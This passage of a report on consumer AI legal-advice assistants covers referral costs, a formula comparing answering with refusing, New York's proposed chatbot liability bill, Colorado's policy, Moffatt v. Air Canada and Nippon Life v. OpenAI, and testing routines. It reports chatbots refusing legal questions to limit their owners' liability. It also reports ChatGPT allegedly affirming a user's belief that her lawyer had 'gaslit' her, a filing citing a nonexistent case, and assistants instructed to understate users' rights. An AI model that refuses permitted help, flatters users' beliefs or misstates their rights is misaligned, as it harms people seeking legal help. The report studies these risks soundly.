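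Some cases need a human adviser, such as an eviction hearing next week or a settlement the person has already signed. Referring these cases to advisers is the most expensive change. If an assistant handles 3,000 conversations a month and refers 5 percent of them, at 40 minutes each, advisers need 100 hours a month. Referring people to a telephone line that nobody answers amounts to refusing them help. A cheaper arrangement is to give the assistant to the advisers, as one company interviewed for a Legal Services Board review does. In the trial of Nava's chatbot, caseworkers gave more accurate answers with its help. However, this arrangement helps only people who reach an adviser.

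Finally, the deployer can publish the assistant's errors by topic and direction. No study appears to have tested whether this improves an assistant. Publishing the errors would let advice charities look for people who were misinformed, and it would have exposed the benefits errors in the earlier example, which were hidden within an overall accuracy of 85 percent. But critics and claimants' lawyers could also use the published errors against the company, which is probably why few companies publish them.

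### Answering or refusing

A refusal cannot misstate the law, so a cautious deployer may have its assistant decline legal questions. Among people with a valid claim, answering leads to more claims than refusing if:

s·c1 + (1 − s)·c0 > r

Here r is the share of people who would claim after a refusal, and the other terms are the accuracy and claim rates from before. The table shows how accurate the assistant has to be, using the same 50 and 5 percent.

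| Invented example of a user | Would claim after a refusal (r) | Answering is better if accuracy is above |
|---|---|---|
| Has nobody else to ask | 10% | 11% |
| Might ask a friend or search the web | 30% | 56% |
| Has a union representative ready to help | 45% | 89% |

People with no other source of help therefore lose the most when an assistant refuses, since they could gain even from a mediocre one. Few chatbot users in the JUSTICE study were in that position, but the Victorian survey found that many people who look for help elsewhere don't get what they want.

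People with no valid claim need more accurate answers. With the rates used earlier for this group (10 percent claim without advice, 4 percent after a correct answer and 40 percent after a wrong one), answering reduces invalid claims only if the assistant is right more than 83 percent of the time. The formula also gives all claims equal weight, although a wrong answer about an eviction, which can lead to someone losing their home, is more serious than one about a toaster.

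The assistant can often give a partial answer. If a user asks whether their dismissal was unfair, it could say that this depends on the employer's reasons and procedure, state the time limit, and give the number of the free helpline run by Acas, the British workplace conciliation service. A deployer can also limit the assistant to one subject that it can check thoroughly. Several companies told the Legal Services Board's reviewers that they had done this. Such a tool suits people with a single, clear problem, but another provider said that its users have interconnected money, housing and family problems, which they may not recognise as legal.

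### Should the law restrict AI legal advice?

In England and Wales, anyone may give legal advice, because the law reserves only certain activities, such as conducting litigation, to regulated lawyers. American states prohibit the unauthorised practice of law, and many define it broadly enough to include advice.

According to Dechert's *Artificial Advice, Real Liability*, a New York bill would bar chatbots from giving "any substantive response, information, or advice" of a kind that licensing laws reserve to professionals such as lawyers, and would let users sue. According to JD Supra's *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, a notice that the chatbot is not human would not protect its owner. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) page shows that the bill as first introduced also covered government bodies, so it would have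 applied to New York City's own chatbot. The bill went to the Senate's Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, and LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) lists it as still there.

A committee of the New York State Bar Association (2026) supports the bill because chatbots increasingly give the detailed advice that people used to get from licensed professionals. A commentator in Bloomberg Law (*New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws*, 2026) accepts that a chatbot claiming to be a lawyer is dangerous, but objects that the bill covers far more than impersonation and leaves courts to guess which answers are lawful. The bill would also make chatbot owners liable for answering but not for refusing, so refusing would be their safest course.

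Supporters of restriction can point out that users cannot judge the advice, and that one error can reach thousands of them. Professional oversight and a complaints process protect a solicitor's client, but may not protect a chatbot user. In *Family law AI tools "could make conflict worse"*, Hilborne (2026) reports two further concerns about family disputes from Natalie Byrom, a former adviser to the English courts. Byrom's first concern is that chatbots tend to confirm what users already believe, which can make reasonable people less willing to compromise. Her second is that they may draw people away from good free advice services that took decades to build.

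One argument for allowing AI advice is that few people have a lawyer. Bednarz and colleagues calculate that each lawyer would have to increase free work from 30 hours a year to more than 900 to give some help to every American household with a legal need. They also argue that rules on who may practise law have protected lawyers' incomes as well as the public. During the Depression, bar associations stopped motoring clubs from handling tens of thousands of claims a year for members, although there was no documented evidence that the clubs harmed them. Today, reports of unlicensed advisers often come from lawyers rather than dissatisfied customers.

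The two sides disagree mainly about what people would do without the chatbot. Even a fairly accurate chatbot can leave people worse off if they would otherwise have gone to a competent adviser, but most would not have gone to one. This favours allowing AI advice with safeguards over banning it. But nobody has measured how many valid claims either policy would produce, and Bednarz and colleagues acknowledge that evidence on consumer outcomes is limited.

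Colorado has tried a middle course. In September 2025, the office that disciplines the state's lawyers announced that it would not prosecute providers of legal technology who meet certain conditions. Providers must involve a lawyer, tell users that they are not getting advice from one, get their consent, disclose privacy practices, and give refunds for unfinished work. The policy excludes cases that could lead to imprisonment or affect a child's safety or a parent's rights. A minority of the drafting group opposed those exclusions because so many people in such cases have no help.

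The policy doesn't change the law, and it offers no defence if a user sues. It also doesn't require providers to report results, so Colorado won't learn from it whether more people made valid claims. Requiring a lawyer's involvement raises the price, and some participants in Bednarz and colleagues' workshops thought this could restore the barrier the policy was meant to lower.

Company policies also restrict AI legal advice, and they can change overnight. In its complaint against OpenAI, the insurer Nippon Life (2026) says that OpenAI amended its terms on 29 October 2025 to prohibit people from using ChatGPT to provide tailored legal advice. Hilborne reports that Microsoft says people should not use Copilot in ways that could affect someone's legal status or rights, yet family judges in England have been using a secure version of it. Terms like these do little to change how chatbots answer.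 In Escher and colleagues' audit, most replies contained advice reserved for lawyers.

### Standards that assume a lawyer

The Legal Services Board's *Existing Standards for AI-Powered Business-to-Consumer Lawtech* (2026) reviewed 234 documents from 70 organisations in eight jurisdictions. It found almost no standards written for AI legal tools that consumers use directly, so deployers of these tools have little to follow. Of the documents, 135 (58 percent) were non-binding guidance and only 18 (8 percent) were binding regulation. Most of the rest, such as technical standards and codes of practice, are generally voluntary too, so the share that cannot be enforced is higher than 58 percent.

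The documents generally assume that the public receives AI output through a professional. They are weakest on identifying vulnerable people, referring users to human help, and handling complaints. The Legal Ombudsman can consider complaints only about authorised lawyers and firms, so it can't help most people misled by a chatbot. Most of the developers and others the reviewers interviewed could not name a standard that applied to AI in legal services.

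The review says that an imperfect tool may be better than no help, and that 32 percent of adults with a legal problem have an unmet need. The Legal Services Board's summary (2026) describes all of these people as receiving no professional support, but the review's figure also includes those whose help was poor or late. The summary also reports that 57 percent of 1,000 people surveyed preferred mandatory regulation to voluntary standards alone. *AI in Legal Services* (Keating and Gosling, 2026), the full report of that research, found that younger people, ethnic minorities and regular AI users were less keen on mandatory rules. Participants accepted that free services might be worse than paid ones, but not that they should be less safe.

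The regulator has also asked for studies of how people's use of AI changes over time and how they move between unregulated tools and regulated providers, according to the Law Gazette. Those studies would help estimate r, the share of people who would claim if the assistant refused.

### Moffatt and the Air Canada chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply.

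Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the discount on 17 November. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. In February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, and an employee admitted that the reply contained "misleading words". The employee added that it had linked to a page with the correct rule.

Moffatt, who had no lawyer, brought a small claim against the airline at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this argument "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. The link did not help Air Canada either, because Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to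 check one part of the website against another.

He found that the airline had committed negligent misrepresentation. It owed its customer a duty of care, it had carelessly given out wrong information, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada had to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. (The ticket prices set out in the decision imply damages of $670.88. Two $10 slips in the arithmetic both went against Moffatt.)

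As Business Law Today points out, this was not a court decision, so its influence elsewhere depends on how persuasive judges find it. The error was also of a kind that is easier to prove, because the chatbot overstated the passenger's rights and the airline revealed the mistake by refusing to pay. If the chatbot had wrongly said that Air Canada had no bereavement fare, Moffatt could have made the same legal arguments, but he would probably have paid full price and never found out. A company that wants only to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to make its chatbot understate customers' rights.

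### Liability since Moffatt

A suit now before a federal court in Illinois also concerns a chatbot that allegedly encouraged someone to claim too much. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability insurance claim with Nippon Life in January 2024 and gave up any right to reopen it. A year later she wanted to challenge the settlement, and her lawyer told her that she couldn't. According to the insurer, she put her correspondence with the lawyer into ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and ChatGPT said he had. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to try to reopen the case and to file more than 60 documents across two lawsuits. One of the documents cited a case that did not exist.

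Nippon Life sued OpenAI on 4 March 2026. It alleges that OpenAI induced Dela Torre to break the settlement, assisted her abuse of the courts and practised law without a licence. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a tool that helps people get access to justice, and that users are responsible for misusing it. It also argues that ChatGPT predicts words and so cannot have the knowledge or intent that the claims require. Nippon Life replies that the relevant intent is OpenAI's, and that the way the company trained the model shows it. The insurer has also cited OpenAI's description of its own agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal during a hacking incident.

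*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) notes that the insurer sued under a nineteenth-century law about unlicensed individuals, although a 1917 Illinois law against corporations providing legal services seems to fit better. The case was still pending in October 2026, and the allegations are unproven. If Nippon Life wins, people sued by a chatbot's users will have a new way to recover their costs. This would discourage developers from letting chatbots overstate users' rights, but it would give no remedy to users whose rights a chatbot had understated.

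Those users can rarely win compensation for themselves. Amir and colleagues note that providers' terms of service often disclaim liability, that proving how an AI error caused a loss is expensive, and that a small company may have too little money to pay. Suing also takes the legal knowledge that the person was asking the chatbot for. Amir and colleagues propose that providers carry insurance with premiums that rise with their error rates, so that all users share the cost of the rare serious mistake without a lawyer checking each answer. But if insurers set premiums by payouts, the premiums will reflect only the errors that users discover. An insurer that also audited the answers could charge for understatement that users don't notice.

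Regulators can act without waiting for an injured user. The US Federal Trade Commission required DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", to pay $193,000 in an order that became final in February 2025. The commission said the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. Hilborne reports that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has investigated a family law service over concerns that the service was misleading consumers.

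### When the deployer is the other side

Air Canada's chatbot overstated a passenger's rights, but an airline saves money when its chatbot understates them. Landlords and employers also save money when their assistants understate people's rights on repairs or dismissal. A benefits agency has a legal duty to pay people what they are owed, but it may also have a budget to protect and a fear of paying the wrong person. Even if none of these organisations intends harm, the remaining errors will increasingly be understatements if staff correct the mistakes that cost the organisation money and nobody complains about the others.

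The deployer can check whether its own instructions or documents are causing errors by putting the same questions to its assistant and to the underlying model without those additions. Suppose the company's version understates refund rights in 12 of 100 answers and the plain model does so in 4. The extra errors come from something the company added, perhaps an instruction to "protect margins" or a returns policy that omits customers' legal rights. If both versions make the same number of errors, the errors may come from the model itself, but the deployer still has to fix them.

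An organisation in this position should have an outsider, such as a consumer charity, write the answer key and mark the replies. It should never judge the assistant by how few refunds or complaints follow. The assistant should say which organisation it belongs to, separate company policy from the law, and tell people where to get independent advice before they accept an offer. These measures will lead the company to pay valid claims that it would otherwise not have paid. British consumer law already forbids traders to mislead customers about their rights, so a company has no good reason to count these payments as a loss.

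### A proposed routine

The proposed routine below is built from the tests described so far, but nobody has tried it as a whole. The small deployer is a housing charity with 500 conversations a month, and the large one is a bank or government agency with 500,000.

| When | Small deployer | Large deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Write 30 questions with answer keys and run each ten times. Include unclear wording, missing facts and cases where the answer is no. Try hesitant and confident versions | Do the same with several hundred questions per major topic, marked by two specialists. Test several signals of identity. Launch in stages, in random order |
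| Every month | Read 50 random conversations. Rerun ten questions and any affected by a change in the law | Mark 1,000 random conversations by topic and direction. Search all of them for known dangerous advice. Rerun the full test after any change to the model |
| Every year | Follow up about 200 users by telephone. Replace a third of the questions. Publish errors by direction | Run a trial that counts valid and invalid claims for each main group. Compare with outside records. Pay for an independent audit and publish it |

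The charity's launch test produces 300 replies. A specialist needs about 30 hours for the test, allowing three minutes a reply and half an hour to write each answer key. The monthly work takes about a day. A sample of 50 conversations has a 92 percent chance of including an error that occurs in one conversation in 20, but only a 40 percent chance of including one that occurs in one in 100.

Rare errors are a harder problem for the large deployer. A mistake in one conversation in 10,000 would affect 50 people a month, and a random sample of 1,000 would miss it nine times out of ten. The deployer should therefore search every conversation for particular kinds of dangerous advice, such as telling tenants to stop paying rent.

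The deployer should halt the service immediately after one confirmed case in which the assistant gives a deadline that is too long or encourages something that could lead to a person losing their home, job or liberty. For less serious mistakes, the deployer can suspend a topic when the same error appears in three of ten runs of a question. An error that occurs in 5 percent of runs would meet this threshold in only about one in 90 tests. If a gap between groups reappears on new cases and the deployer cannot fix it quickly, they should also suspend the topic.

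Halting the assistant will also deprive people of its correct answers, so the deployer should close only the affected topic where it can, and replace it with a short text checked by a specialist, the deadline, and a way to reach a human adviser. It should shut down the whole assistant if the fault could affect any topic, for example after an update that makes the model agree with whatever users suggest.

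Before reopening a topic, the deployer should rerun its test questions and add new ones, in case the fix works only for the wording that revealed the fault. Meanwhile, staff should search the logs for everyone who got the wrong answer and contact them, starting with those closest to their deadline to claim.
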